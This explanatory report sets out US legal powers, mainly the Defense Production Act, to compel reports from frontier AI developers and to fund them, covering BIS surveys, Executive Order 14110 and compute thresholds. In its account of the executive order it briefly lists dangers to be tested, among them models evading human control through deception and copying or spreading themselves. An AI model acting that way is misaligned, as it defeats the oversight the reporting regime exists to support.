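# Government powers to demand information about frontier AI development and to fund it

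## The powers in question and the law behind them

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. The United States has no licensing law for such models, so companies can train them without official permission. The government can still order companies to report what they are doing, and it can pay for capacity it wants. The main American statute for both powers is the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), passed during the Korean War, which lets the President direct, survey and finance industry for national defense. State laws, bills in Congress and European Union law are also relevant.

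The case for ordering reports rests on the fact that developers know more about their work than officials do. A developer knows what it is training, on which machines, and how the model performed in tests, while officials know only what the developer publishes or tells them and what any outsider can observe, such as a building permit or a new power line. It is hard to tell from outside a data centre whether the machines are training a new model or answering customers' questions, and a test run in private leaves no outward sign.

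Four technical terms recur in the law. A training run is the computation, lasting weeks or months, that produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in that run, which laws write as a power of ten, such as 10^26. A computing cluster is many AI chips in one place, networked so that they can work on a single training run. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Red-teaming is an evaluation in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour.

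A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and doing useful work 40% of the time, would perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days. A developer can calculate a training run's operations before it begins, but can learn what the model can do only by evaluating it during the run or afterwards. This is why lawmakers who want early notice tend to set their thresholds in operations. The number of operations is an imperfect stand-in for capability, since two models trained with the same compute can differ a good deal in what they can do.

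### Reports, inspections, agreements and payments

A reporting order requires a company to answer questions or face a penalty. But the company's own staff write the answers, and officials learn only about what they thought to ask. In an inspection, officials or experts working for them examine the records, the machines or the model itself. This can expose a false or incomplete report, but it requires a legal right of entry and people who understand what they are looking at.

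Access by agreement works differently, because the company can refuse. A developer might let a government laboratory test a model before release, which can go deeper than a written questionnaire. The arrangement lasts only as long as both sides want it to. Funding is also voluntary for the recipient. A government can offer a grant, loan or contract and make reporting or testing a condition of the money. The condition binds only companies that accept, and these may not include the ones officials most want to hear from.

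### Why an executive order needs a statute

In the United States, the compulsory measures need a basis in law. An executive order is a President's written instruction to the executive branch, and officials must carry it out as far as the law allows. It can impose a duty on a private company only if the Constitution or an act of Congress gives the President the power to do so.

The leading case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, dates from the Korean War, as does the DPA. In April 1952 President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills to head off a strike. The Supreme Court held the order unlawful because neither a statute nor the President's constitutional powers authorised it. The DPA did contain a power to requisition property at the time, but Truman had not followed the required procedure, which the government's lawyers called too cumbersome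 for the crisis. An order that relies on a statute must therefore fit the terms of the power Congress granted, and a statute on a related subject is not enough.

The authority to demand information from an AI developer starts with Congress, which gives a power to the President. The President delegates it to a department, and the department issues a rule or survey that the company must answer. The demand fails if any of these steps is missing. A later President can withdraw an executive order with a signature, and Congress can repeal the statute or let it expire.

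### The Defense Production Act

Neenan and Nicastro's history for the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (2023), traces the DPA to the First and Second War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942. The 1942 act already let the President obtain information, records and reports, but only as needed to enforce that act. Much of this wartime authority lapsed after 1945. When the Korean War began in June 1950, the Truman administration asked for new powers, and Congress enacted the DPA on 8 September.

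The original Act had seven titles. Four went well beyond procurement, allowing the President to requisition property, fix wages and prices, force the settlement of some labour disputes and control consumer credit. Congress let those four end in 1953. Because the 1950 bill dealt with credit and prices, it went to the banking committees. Their successors, the House Financial Services Committee and the Senate Banking Committee, still have jurisdiction over the Act, so committees that deal mainly with finance have first say over a power to question AI developers.

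Three titles of the Defense Production Act (DPA) remain. Title I lets the President require companies to accept government orders and put them ahead of other work. Title III lets him offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies to expand production. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) adds that certain Canadian, British and Australian businesses can also receive this help, and that Congress pays for it through appropriations to the DPA Fund. Title VII holds the general provisions, including the definitions, the rules for voluntary agreements with industry, and the clause that ends the Act. Section 705, also in Title VII, lets the President require information and reports from any person.

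All the major powers depend on one defined term. A President who uses them must be able to connect the use to "national defense", and section 702 of the Act defines that phrase far more widely than ordinary speech would. It covers:

- programs for military and energy production or construction;
- military or critical infrastructure assistance to a foreign nation;
- homeland security, stockpiling and space;
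- any activity directly related to these;
- emergency preparedness under the Stafford Act, the federal disaster-relief law;
- the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure.

Neenan and Nicastro write that Congress has gradually expanded the Act beyond military supply to cover natural disasters, terrorist attacks and other emergencies.

The definition does not mention artificial intelligence or computing. To bring a frontier model within it, an official has to argue from what the model is for or what it might do, such as its use in a weapons programme or its potential to help someone attack the electricity grid. Several of the listed subjects are broad enough to allow such an argument, but they do not guarantee that it will succeed. S. 3600, a bill in the Congress of 2025–26, would add housing to the definition, which suggests that its sponsors did not think the existing wording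 covered every national need.

The statement of purposes at the front of *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (1950) also bears on the power to ask questions. In it, the U.S. Congress declares it national policy that the agencies responsible for defense acquisition should "continuously assess" whether domestic industry can meet production requirements in peacetime and in emergencies. The policy extends to subcontractors, materials, skilled labour and technical personnel. It underlies the industrial base assessment, a government study that uses compulsory surveys to determine whether industry can supply what national defense needs. The policy is about productive capacity, and the use of the DPA for AI safety depends on the harder question of whether a product's dangers count as part of that subject.

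The statute gives most of its powers to "the President", who has delegated many of them through Executive Order 13603 of March 2012, which is still in force. The order divides the Title I powers among Cabinet secretaries and lets department heads make many of the Title III decisions. The Defense Department administers most Title III assistance, and the Secretary of Defense manages the Fund. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that also runs export controls, conducts the industrial base surveys. Before the government makes purchases or purchase commitments or pays subsidies under section 303, the President must determine that certain conditions exist. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) notes that he cannot delegate that step.

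### The sunset

The DPA has always had an expiry date, or sunset. Most of its powers end on the date in section 717(a) unless Congress extends it, and the Congressional Research Service counts at least 53 reauthorizations of provisions of the Act since 1950. Lapses are uncommon, but the Act expired on 20 October 1990 and Congress did not renew it until 17 August 1991, when it backdated the renewal to cover the gap. Backdating can validate what officials did during a lapse, but it probably could not be used to punish a company for refusing a demand that no statute supported at the time.

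Congress renewed the Defense Production Act (DPA) for five years in 2014 and for six in 2018, the second time until 30 September 2025. It did not renew the act again by that date, and the powers lapsed from October to November 2025, during a government shutdown. On 12 November, the House took up the law that ended the shutdown (Congressional Record, 2025). That law also revived the DPA, but only until 30 January 2026. In December 2025, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the annual defence policy law, extended the DPA to 30 September 2026.

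The next extension came in a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies funded while Congress works on the annual spending bills. Section 2004 of the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027 (H.R. 6500), as printed in the Congressional Record (2026), changes the date in section 717(a) of the DPA from "September 30, 2026" to "December 11, 2026". This change was needed because funding an agency does not in itself prolong a power that has its own expiry date. The House cleared the bill on 1 September by 370 votes to 48, according to *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* (2026), a bulletin from the trade association ASA. The President signed it the next day, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

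In the first days of December, it was still unclear what would happen after the 11th. CBS News reported on 30 November, in *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*, that another stopgap appeared inevitable and that the White House had suggested one running to 31 March. The Rio Times reported in *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026) that on 3 December no stopgap had passed and the defence policy bill was also pending. Either bill could include a further DPA extension, since Congress had used both kinds of law to extend the DPA within the previous thirteen months. The House had passed its defence bill for fiscal 2027 in July. The Senate had failed to open debate on its own version, so negotiators had to work informally from the House text and a committee draft, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026).

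The DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688), a bill for a longer renewal, would move the sunset to 30 September 2031. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it 41–0 in April 2026, but it had no Senate companion as of mid-August. If Congress does not enact the bill before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, it will expire, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers.

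Short extensions give members of Congress more time to consider changes to the Act, as the Congressional Research Service points out, but they fit badly with a continuing duty to report. The September law added 72 days. A rule requiring quarterly reports would have had at most one deadline in that time, and a department drafting a new rule could not have been sure it would still have the power to issue it when it finished. The same uncertainty probably affects the financing of large construction projects, because the government needs its authority on the day it signs.

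### What survives a lapse

The Congressional Research Service lists four provisions that have no sunset: sections 4514, 4557, 4558 and 4565 of title 50 of the United States Code. The table lists them alongside the powers that matter most for AI.

| DPA section | 50 U.S.C. | Subject | If the Act lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 4511 | Priority orders and allocation | Ends, apart from an energy power |
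| 104 | 4514 | Limits on price controls and on compelled work on chemical or biological weapons | Continues |
| 301–303 | 4531–4533 | Loan guarantees, loans, purchases and subsidies | Ends |
| 705 | 4555 | Information and reports | Ends |
| 707 | 4557 | Protection from liability for obeying DPA orders | Continues |
| 708 | 4558 | Voluntary agreements with industry | Continues |
| 721 | 4565 | Review of foreign acquisitions | Continues |

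The exempt provisions do not include section 705 or any part of Title III. If the Act lapses, the President would lose both the DPA's power to demand information and its power to make new loans and purchases. Section 708's framework for voluntary agreements would remain, so officials could still bring AI companies together, but they could not require answers from a company that stayed away.

The exception in the first row is section 101(c), which lets the President prioritise contracts for materials, equipment and services to maximise domestic energy supplies, if he makes certain findings. Congress added it in 1975 and specified in the same law that this authority would survive the DPA's expiry unless a later statute expressly said otherwise. If the DPA lapsed, the President could therefore still speed up some work on the energy supplies that data centres depend on, but could not use the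 DPA to demand information about what the data centres are doing.

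## The power to demand information from industry

Section 705 of the DPA has five subsections. The first gives the President the power to demand information and sets conditions on that power. The other four cover where a company must produce its documents, the penalties for refusing, the confidentiality of the answers and the rights of witnesses.

### Who must answer, and for what purpose

The power applies to "any person", which the U.S. Congress defined to include individuals, corporations, partnerships, associations, other organised groups, and state and local governments. Under the regulation in BIS's *Industrial Base Surveys*, the term also covers federal agencies, and an organised group may be a labour union, an academic institution or a charity. A recipient does not need a defence contract, so officials could send questions to a university laboratory or a non-profit AI developer.

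The President may obtain information, require people to submit reports and keep records, inspect books, premises and property, and take sworn testimony. He can do so "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", so a questionnaire with a covering letter can carry legal force.

Officials may use the power for two purposes. The first is to enforce or administer the Act and the orders made under it. For example, if the government has ordered a steel company to fill a military contract first, it can ask for the company's order book to check that it did so. The second is to study whether American industry can support the national defense. Officials would have to rely mainly on this second purpose to get answers from an AI developer that has no earlier order or loan, because a study doesn't require either. They can include firms that do not yet supply the government, because the Act defines the domestic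 industrial base to include those that "would be reasonably expected" to meet defense needs.

Congress attached two conditions to this power and told the President to write them into regulations. Someone with the authority must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry. Officials must also make sure that no federal or "other responsible agency" already has adequate and authoritative data. BIS's own staff decide whether a survey meets both conditions. An AI developer that already reports to a state government could use the second condition to argue that federal officials should get the facts from the state. That argument would fail wherever officials sought information that was not in the state filing.

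The Act also gives some protection to those who must answer. A company can leave its original records in their usual place if it supplies a copy certified under oath or agrees with the government on what the records contain. A witness under subpoena may bring a lawyer and make a record of the testimony.

A lapse of the DPA might not end the power at once. Section 705 gives the President the power while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". The government could argue that this lets it keep collecting information for two years after a lapse, at least to finish inquiries it had already begun. A company could reply that Congress listed the provisions that survive a lapse and left this one out. The government has a stronger case against companies that refused before the lapse, because section 706 preserves prosecutions for offences committed before a power ended.

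### Penalties and confidentiality

If a company does not answer a BIS survey, BIS can issue a subpoena for the same information. If the company refuses again, the government can ask a federal district court to order it to comply, and the court can punish a further refusal as contempt. Anyone who wilfully fails to comply also commits a crime, punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The government can also ask a court for an injunction under Section 706.

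The fine is too small to worry a large company. In November 2024 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates use of the DPA across government, asked Congress to raise the equivalent fine for disobeying Title I orders from $10,000 to $100,000. FEMA explained that the existing amount dated from 1950 and was probably no longer a deterrent, according to *Defense Production Act* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Even $100,000 would mean little to a company that spends billions on a data centre. The risk of prison for an executive, or of contempt penalties, which the Act does not cap, is probably a stronger reason to answer.

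Officials have little recent experience with the more forceful measures. BIS stated in the Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) that for more than a decade it had issued no administrative subpoena, demand for information or inspection authorization under its Title I rules. The statement does not cover subpoenas to companies that ignored a survey, but it suggests that inspecting an AI developer under the DPA would be new to BIS, even if the statute allows it.

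Section 705(d) protects answers that the President considers confidential or that a company asks him to keep confidential. Officials may not publish or disclose them unless the President determines that withholding them is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". The President has delegated that decision to the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who heads BIS. Wilfully breaking the confidentiality rule carries the same maximum fine and prison term as wilfully refusing to answer. BIS treats every survey answer as confidential, even if the company has not asked.

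The exception gives the Under Secretary considerable discretion, and section 705(d) does not require notice to the company before a disclosure. The section restricts only publication and disclosure. It leaves open how officials may use the answers inside the government and whether sending them to another agency counts as disclosure. BIS promises that individual answers will not affect an organisation's eligibility for government funding, but this promise does not cover its export control decisions. A company might therefore reasonably hesitate to describe its foreign customers in detail.

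Under BIS's regulation, a company's duty to answer overrides any non-disclosure agreement with a customer or supplier. Section 707 protects the company from liability for disclosing the information. If a cloud company named a customer in its answer to a compulsory survey and the customer sued, the company could rely on section 707 even if a court later held the survey invalid.

### How BIS conducts a survey

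BIS set out its procedure in Part 702 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. According to Visual Compliance's *U.S. Industrial Base Surveys Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2015), BIS published the final rule on 15 July 2015 and said it wanted to make compliance easier and so produce better studies.

A study usually starts when another federal agency, Congress, the President or an industry asks the Commerce Department to examine a sector, and the requester pays for it. BIS's *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base* lists offices in the Defense Department, the armed services and the Department of Homeland Security among the requesters. Commerce officials told GAO that a study generally takes 12 to 24 months.

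BIS staff then define the scope, check what data the government already has and write the questionnaire. They send it to companies with a letter that explains the aim of the study, how the results will help the government and how BIS will protect the answers. Most questionnaires ask about facilities, products, suppliers, customers, employment, finances, sales, research and equipment. An authorised person at the company must certify that the answers are complete and correct to the best of their knowledge.

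The company has to give the specific facts requested by the deadline in the letter. If BIS asks for figures on each facility and the company supplies only a total, BIS treats the answer as non-compliant and can send it back. A company may ask for more time, but extensions are generally no longer than two weeks, and the original deadline stands until BIS agrees to change it. BIS may excuse a recipient altogether if it:

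- has no physical presence in the United States;
- has no direct or indirect connection with the products, services or technology under study;
- stopped operating more than 12 months before the survey arrived;
- has been in business for less than a year;
- would find it impractical to answer, or would need an unreasonable amount of time.

BIS does not have to grant any of these exemptions. Two could matter in a survey of AI developers, because a foreign developer without an American office could ask to be excused, and so could a well-funded start-up that began training a large model within months of its founding.

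BIS analyses the answers and writes a study with recommendations. The agency that requested the study can use it to decide where to spend money, what to buy or whether to propose a policy change. BIS may publish combined results, but individual answers stay confidential.

### The Paperwork Reduction Act

BIS must also follow the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995, which limits how federal agencies collect information from the public. The law generally applies when an agency asks ten or more persons the same questions, or gives them the same duty to report or keep records. The agency must estimate how long answering will take, publish a notice and allow 60 days for comments. It then sends its proposal to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that oversees agency budgets and regulations, and the public can comment again.

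If OMB approves the collection, it issues a control number that is valid for up to three years. An agency cannot penalise someone for failing to answer a form that lacks a required valid number. BIS has a number for its industrial base studies, 0694-0119, which it prints on individual questionnaires, so it does not need a new one for every sector it examines.

The February 2026 Federal Register notice is an example of the first stage. BIS proposed to collect information in connection with orders under its Title I rules, including orders on copper. It expected 500 respondents to spend 18 hours each, or 9,000 hours a year in total, at an annual cost of $396,000. It asked for comments by 13 April.

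The ten-person threshold could matter for frontier AI because so few companies train the largest models. If BIS sent questions to only six developers, but those six made up all or most of the industry, OMB's regulations would presume that the questions involved ten or more persons, and BIS would have to show that the industry had fewer. BIS could not make that argument for a reporting duty in a general rule, because the regulations treat such a duty as involving ten or more persons, however few companies currently meet its conditions.

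### Surveys of medicines, chips and 3D printing

GAO found that Commerce finished or was working on 17 industrial base assessments between fiscal years 2018 and 2024, or between two and three a year, while the agencies GAO reviewed placed more than 2.5 million priority ratings under Title I. Subjects of the completed assessments included weapon systems, vaccine ingredients and microelectronics. FEMA officials said earlier assessments had been too narrow to show shortages across industry as a whole, and in late 2024 FEMA set up a working group to coordinate them better.

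The survey of active pharmaceutical ingredients, the substances that give medicines their effect, is fairly typical. The health department's preparedness office requested it, and the government announced it in July 2024. BIS planned to question hundreds of manufacturers, distributors, suppliers and customers. The questions covered production, sourcing, customers, supply disruptions, staff, equipment and research, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Feds to probe APIs, search for supply chain risks*. Officials wanted the answers to decide how to fund a more secure supply, which shows how a compulsory survey can inform government spending.

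BIS has also used section 705 for two surveys of computer chips. Congress required the first, and BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions* explained that organisations that supported the design, production or distribution of microelectronics in the United States had to take part. After the report on that survey appeared in December 2023, the Commerce Secretary asked for a closer look at mature-node chips, which use older manufacturing processes and are common in cars, medical devices and other equipment. BIS began the second survey in January 2024 and published the findings on 6 December (BIS, 2024).

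The mature-node survey went beyond chip manufacturers. BIS asked other companies how they obtained their chips, how many came from manufacturers based in China, and whether they could determine this. It told the organisations it contacted that federal law required them to answer. Officials were concerned about national security as well as American capacity, but the security risk lay in depending on a foreign supplier. Some questions about AI would instead concern harm that a product might cause, and a survey asking them would need a further argument.

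The Defense Department, now called the Department of War, and BIS began a survey of additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing, on 16 November 2026. They chose about 500 manufacturers, material producers and service providers to survey, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon and Commerce Launch National Survey to Tear Down Additive Manufacturing Barriers* (2026). The questions cover spending on equipment, how much companies use their machines, supplies of metal powder and other materials, and software. The departments plan to use the combined answers to set common standards for approving printed parts, change procurement policy and decide where to invest. Individual answers are exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records.

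*The Pentagon and Commerce Department Solicit AM Data Nationwide* (2026), a commentary on the trade site 3DPrint.com, predicted that the companies would reply, partly because many depend on military business, but that some would be nervous about giving their secrets to the Commerce Department. The survey began only 25 days before the DPA was due to expire on 11 December. If Congress let the Act lapse, a company that had not yet answered could test whether section 705's two-year extension still required it to answer.

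### One-off studies and continuing duties

In all of these surveys, companies answer questions for a particular study, but in the critical minerals collection of August 2026, the government is managing sales as they happen. On 30 July the President determined that certain recoverable minerals and materials were scarce and essential to national defense. The White House's *Presidential Determination* (2026) covers black mass, the powder left when recyclers shred old batteries, along with used rare-earth magnets and other scrap.

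BIS followed with a temporary rule under Title I. The rule orders the companies concerned to reserve all their monthly sales of black mass and of tungsten scrap for U.S. persons, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). BIS needs information from those companies to administer and enforce the order, so the legal basis for collecting it differs from that of an industry study. Learn Laws' *Commerce Department Seeks Public Comment on Critical Mineral Data Collection* (2026) reported that BIS expected about 600 respondents and a total of 3,126 hours a year. That is a little over five hours each, a modest burden that continues while the order is in force.

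A continuing duty requires a company to report whenever a particular event occurs, such as a sale or the start of a training run, so officials can learn about it while they still have time to act. A study that takes a year or two to prepare may describe an industry that has since changed, and an AI developer could train and release several models in that time. However, a continuing duty also requires the company to keep watching for reportable events, rather than answer once and be finished.

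Section 705 can reasonably be read to allow such duties even without a separate order. It lets the President act by regulation, require reports and make companies keep records, and duties of that kind can last for years. BIS's Title I rules already require companies to keep records of covered transactions for at least three years. The Act's policy that agencies should "continuously assess" industry also fits regular reporting better than an occasional questionnaire.

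The case for a narrower reading rests on Congress's wording. For research into the industrial base, Congress authorised "industry studies", and a study normally has a subject and an end. It also required officials to define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before they begin, which is harder to do for events that have not yet happened. BIS wrote Part 702 with finite projects in mind, and allows extra time only if this will not delay its overall analysis. Officials could get some of the benefits of regular reporting by repeating a survey every year, but each survey would need a defined scope and a reason why existing data were inadequate.

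The ordinary uses described here fit the narrower reading, though past practice does not determine what a statute allows. Companies not under a DPA order answered surveys, while ongoing duties applied to companies whose transactions came under Title I. The 2023 AI reporting requirement departed from that pattern because developers not under such an order had to file ongoing reports.

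## The reporting rules for large training runs, 2023 to 2025

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence, which assigned tasks to most federal departments. Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from the developers of the most powerful models and the owners of the largest computing clusters. The order (Federal Register, 2023) relied on the DPA, and its stated aim was to ensure "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for the national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure. "Continuous availability" is a term about supply, which suits a statute about production, but most of the questions that followed were about safety and security.

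### What developers and cluster owners had to report

The duty applied to any company developing a "dual-use foundation model", or showing an intention to develop one. The order used this term for a model that:

- learned from broad data, generally without human labelling;
- has at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that make up its weights;
- works in a wide range of contexts;
- performs very well, or would after easy changes, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

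Such tasks included helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests.

These developers had to keep the government informed about any current or planned training and the physical and cyber protections around it. They also had to report who owned the model's weights, who held them and how the company protected them. The owner and the holder may differ, for instance when a developer stores its weights with a cloud company. Protection matters because anyone who obtains a copy of the weights can run the model and try to remove its safeguards.

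Finally, companies had to report the model's results in red-team tests and describe what they had done to meet their safety objectives. The order required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, to write guidance on such tests. Until NIST did so, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already run on four dangers: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and the model's ability to copy or spread itself. Section 4.2(a) did not itself require companies to run tests, so a developer that had never checked its model for help with biological weapons had no result to report, though officials would at least have learned from its answer that it had not checked.

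Owners of large clusters had less to report. They had to say that a cluster existed, where it was and how much computing power it had, even if they trained no models themselves, but not what the machines were doing or for whom. Officials could still have compared the two sets of reports and questioned a company that had enough machines to train a very large model in a month but reported no training.

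### The interim thresholds and the arithmetic behind them

Section 4.2(b) told the Secretary of Commerce to set and regularly update the technical conditions for reporting, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Until the Secretary set them, interim thresholds applied. A developer had to report a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences, such as DNA. An owner had to report a cluster if its machines were in a single data centre, were connected by a network carrying more than 100 gigabits a second, and had a combined theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations a second for training AI.

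The thresholds for models and clusters fit together. The time a training run needs is:

time in seconds = total operations ÷ (maximum operations per second × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a cluster's maximum speed that goes into useful work. It is always below 100%, mostly because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. A cluster with a maximum speed of 10^20 operations a second would take 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations at 100% utilisation. At 40% utilisation it would take about 29 days, so the smallest reportable cluster could train a reportable model in about a month.

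| Maximum speed of cluster (operations per second) | Time to 10^26 at 40% utilisation | Time to 10^23 at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^19 | 145 days | 3.5 hours |
| 10^20 | 29 days | 42 minutes |
| 10^21 | 2.9 days | 4 minutes |

The owner of the cluster in the first row would not have had to report it, but a developer that used it for five months to train one model would have had to report the training. A developer also could not avoid reporting by splitting a run across several small data centres, because the threshold for models applied to the total computation used in training.

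The compute threshold for biological models is a thousand times lower, presumably because a model that specialises in genes or proteins could be dangerous at a much smaller scale. Such a model does not clearly meet the definition of a dual-use foundation model, which refers to training on broad data and use in a wide range of contexts. A company with a narrow biological model might have argued that section 4.2(a) did not apply to it, even though section 4.2(b) set a threshold for such models.

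### The survey of early 2024

In January 2024, Commerce Secretary Raimondo said at a Hoover Institution event at Stanford that the administration was preparing to use the DPA to make technology companies tell the government about models trained with a large amount of computing power (Akin, *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government*, 2024). BIS issued a mandatory survey on 26 January, two days before the 90-day deadline.

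On 29 January the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) announced that agencies had completed all their 90-day tasks. It said the administration had used the DPA to compel developers to report "vital information, especially AI safety test results", and that companies also had to report large clusters. It did not mention a survey, and lawyers commenting in Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* on the rule that BIS proposed that September still had to infer that the White House had meant one.

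BIS has said little about which companies it surveyed, describing them as those it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. It later wrote that it had collected information through the survey, and it set out separate arrangements for companies that had completed it, so some companies did answer. BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) called the survey a "pilot survey", a term the White House had not used in January.

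BIS has not publicly said who the recipients were, how many there were, or whether any refused. In September 2024 it estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, which suggests a small survey, although BIS could also have written to companies below the thresholds. In a 2025 statement to the Office of Management and Budget, BIS listed a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Assessment" among the surveys it had conducted, along with those on chips and medicines, but gave no other details. BIS published findings from its two chip surveys but does not appear to have published any from this one.

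The small number of companies may be part of the reason. If five developers answer a question about security spending, each can subtract its own figure from a published total and make a fair guess about the others. BIS could still have published its questions and the number of companies that answered.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

The order required information "on an ongoing basis", which a single survey could not provide. On 9 September 2024 BIS released a proposed rule that would have added section 702.7 to its regulations on industrial base surveys. The Federal Register notice, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), gave the rule's text and the reasons for it, and set a deadline of 11 October for comments.

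BIS connected each group of questions to the defense industry. Makers of aircraft, surveillance equipment and security software already used AI, so the government needed to know which companies could supply powerful models and whether it should stimulate their development. It also needed to know whether the models were reliable enough for military products, in which an accident could kill someone, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. Finally, BIS argued that industry had to prepare for hostile states and groups that might use such models to develop weapons. Wilson Sonsini noted in *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* that the first of these reasons opened a way to government funding, because the reports would show officials where to spend it. Critics at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued that parts of the order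 exceeded the President's powers under the DPA.

The rule applied to any "covered U.S. person", which meant citizens, permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and organisations formed under American law, including their foreign branches. An American company could not have avoided the rule by training a model at a foreign branch, but a subsidiary incorporated abroad might have fallen outside the definition because it is a separate legal entity. A separate proposal for cloud providers addressed foreign developers that rented American machines.

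A company had to notify BIS by email if it conducted a training run of more than 10^26 operations, acquired or developed a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The process then had several steps:

1. Notifications were due on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. A notification due on 15 April had to include everything planned until 15 October.
2. BIS would reply with detailed questions, which the company had to answer within 30 calendar days.
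3. If BIS found a notification or an answer incomplete, the company had 14 days to correct it, and a further 14 each time the correction was also incomplete.
4. If BIS needed an answer clarified, the company had seven days, with the option of asking for more time.
5. A company with nothing new to report had to confirm this every quarter. After seven such confirmations in a row it could stop until it had something to report.

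The questions would cover the subjects in the executive order, but BIS reserved the right to ask about others. BIS did not set itself a deadline for sending the questions, and the rule did not require a company to wait for BIS's approval before it began training.

If the rule had been in force in 2025, a developer with a cluster at the threshold could have planned to start a training run on 1 May. At 40% utilisation, the run would have passed 10^26 operations around 30 May. If the plan existed by 15 April, the developer would have had to report it then, and if BIS sent questions the next day, the answers would have been due on 16 May, about halfway through. If the developer had decided on the run on 20 April, its notification would not have been due until 15 July, six weeks after the run passed the threshold, and BIS might have waited until mid-August for detailed answers. Companies usually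 plan their largest runs well ahead, so the six-month look-ahead would probably have caught most of them. It would have worked less well for a company that changed its plans or had spare machines.

BIS estimated that the rule would take companies 5,000 hours a year in total. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of work for one person. An ordinary BIS survey takes an average of 11 hours, according to an estimate BIS gave the Office of Management and Budget in 2025. The companies could easily cover the cost of eight weeks of staff time, but the work would have fallen on the few people who understood the training, the security and the tests, sometimes while a run was in progress.

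### How the rule would have counted machines and operations

BIS kept the threshold of 10^26 operations for general models and left biological models to a separate survey. It changed the definition of a cluster in three ways.

| Condition | Order of October 2023 | Proposed rule of September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Location | In a single data centre | No such condition |
| Network speed | Over 100 gigabits a second | Over 300 gigabits a second |
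| Maximum speed for AI training | 10^20 operations a second | Over 10^20 operations a second, without sparsity |

The first change would have widened the definition. Under the order, an owner with machines in two neighbouring buildings might have argued that these were two data centres, each below the threshold. BIS would have counted the machines together if a fast enough network connected them, directly or through other machines. The higher minimum network speed would have narrowed the definition by excluding groups of machines with slower connections, which are less suitable for training one large model.

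"Without sparsity" excludes the speed that some AI chips gain by skipping part of the arithmetic when many of the numbers are zero. Manufacturers sometimes advertise a speed that includes this gain and can be twice the ordinary figure. An owner who used the advertised speed might have reported a cluster that was only half the threshold size.

In the rule, BIS also followed industry practice by counting the most common calculation in AI training, which multiplies two numbers and adds a third, as two operations. A developer that counted it as one would have recorded a run of 1.6 × 10^26 operations as 0.8 × 10^26 and concluded that it did not have to report the run.

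BIS defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including both initial training and later fine-tuning, but it did not clearly say whether a company had to add the computation from the two together. A model with 6 × 10^25 operations of initial training and 5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, would exceed the threshold only if the company had to add them. It was also unclear how to treat the computation that one model uses to write training material for another.

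### What the commenters wanted changed

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group, raised this problem in its comment, noting that there are several methods of calculating training compute, each with advantages and drawbacks (SIIA 2024). It asked BIS to make sure that developers measured compute in a reasonably consistent way. That would have helped officials as much as companies, because a threshold does not apply equally to developers who count differently. SIIA also wanted BIS to ask only for the facts most important to national security, which it said would reduce the burden on industry and keep the amount of information manageable for BIS. It had reason to worry about scope, since the rule set no limit on the subjects BIS could add to its questions.

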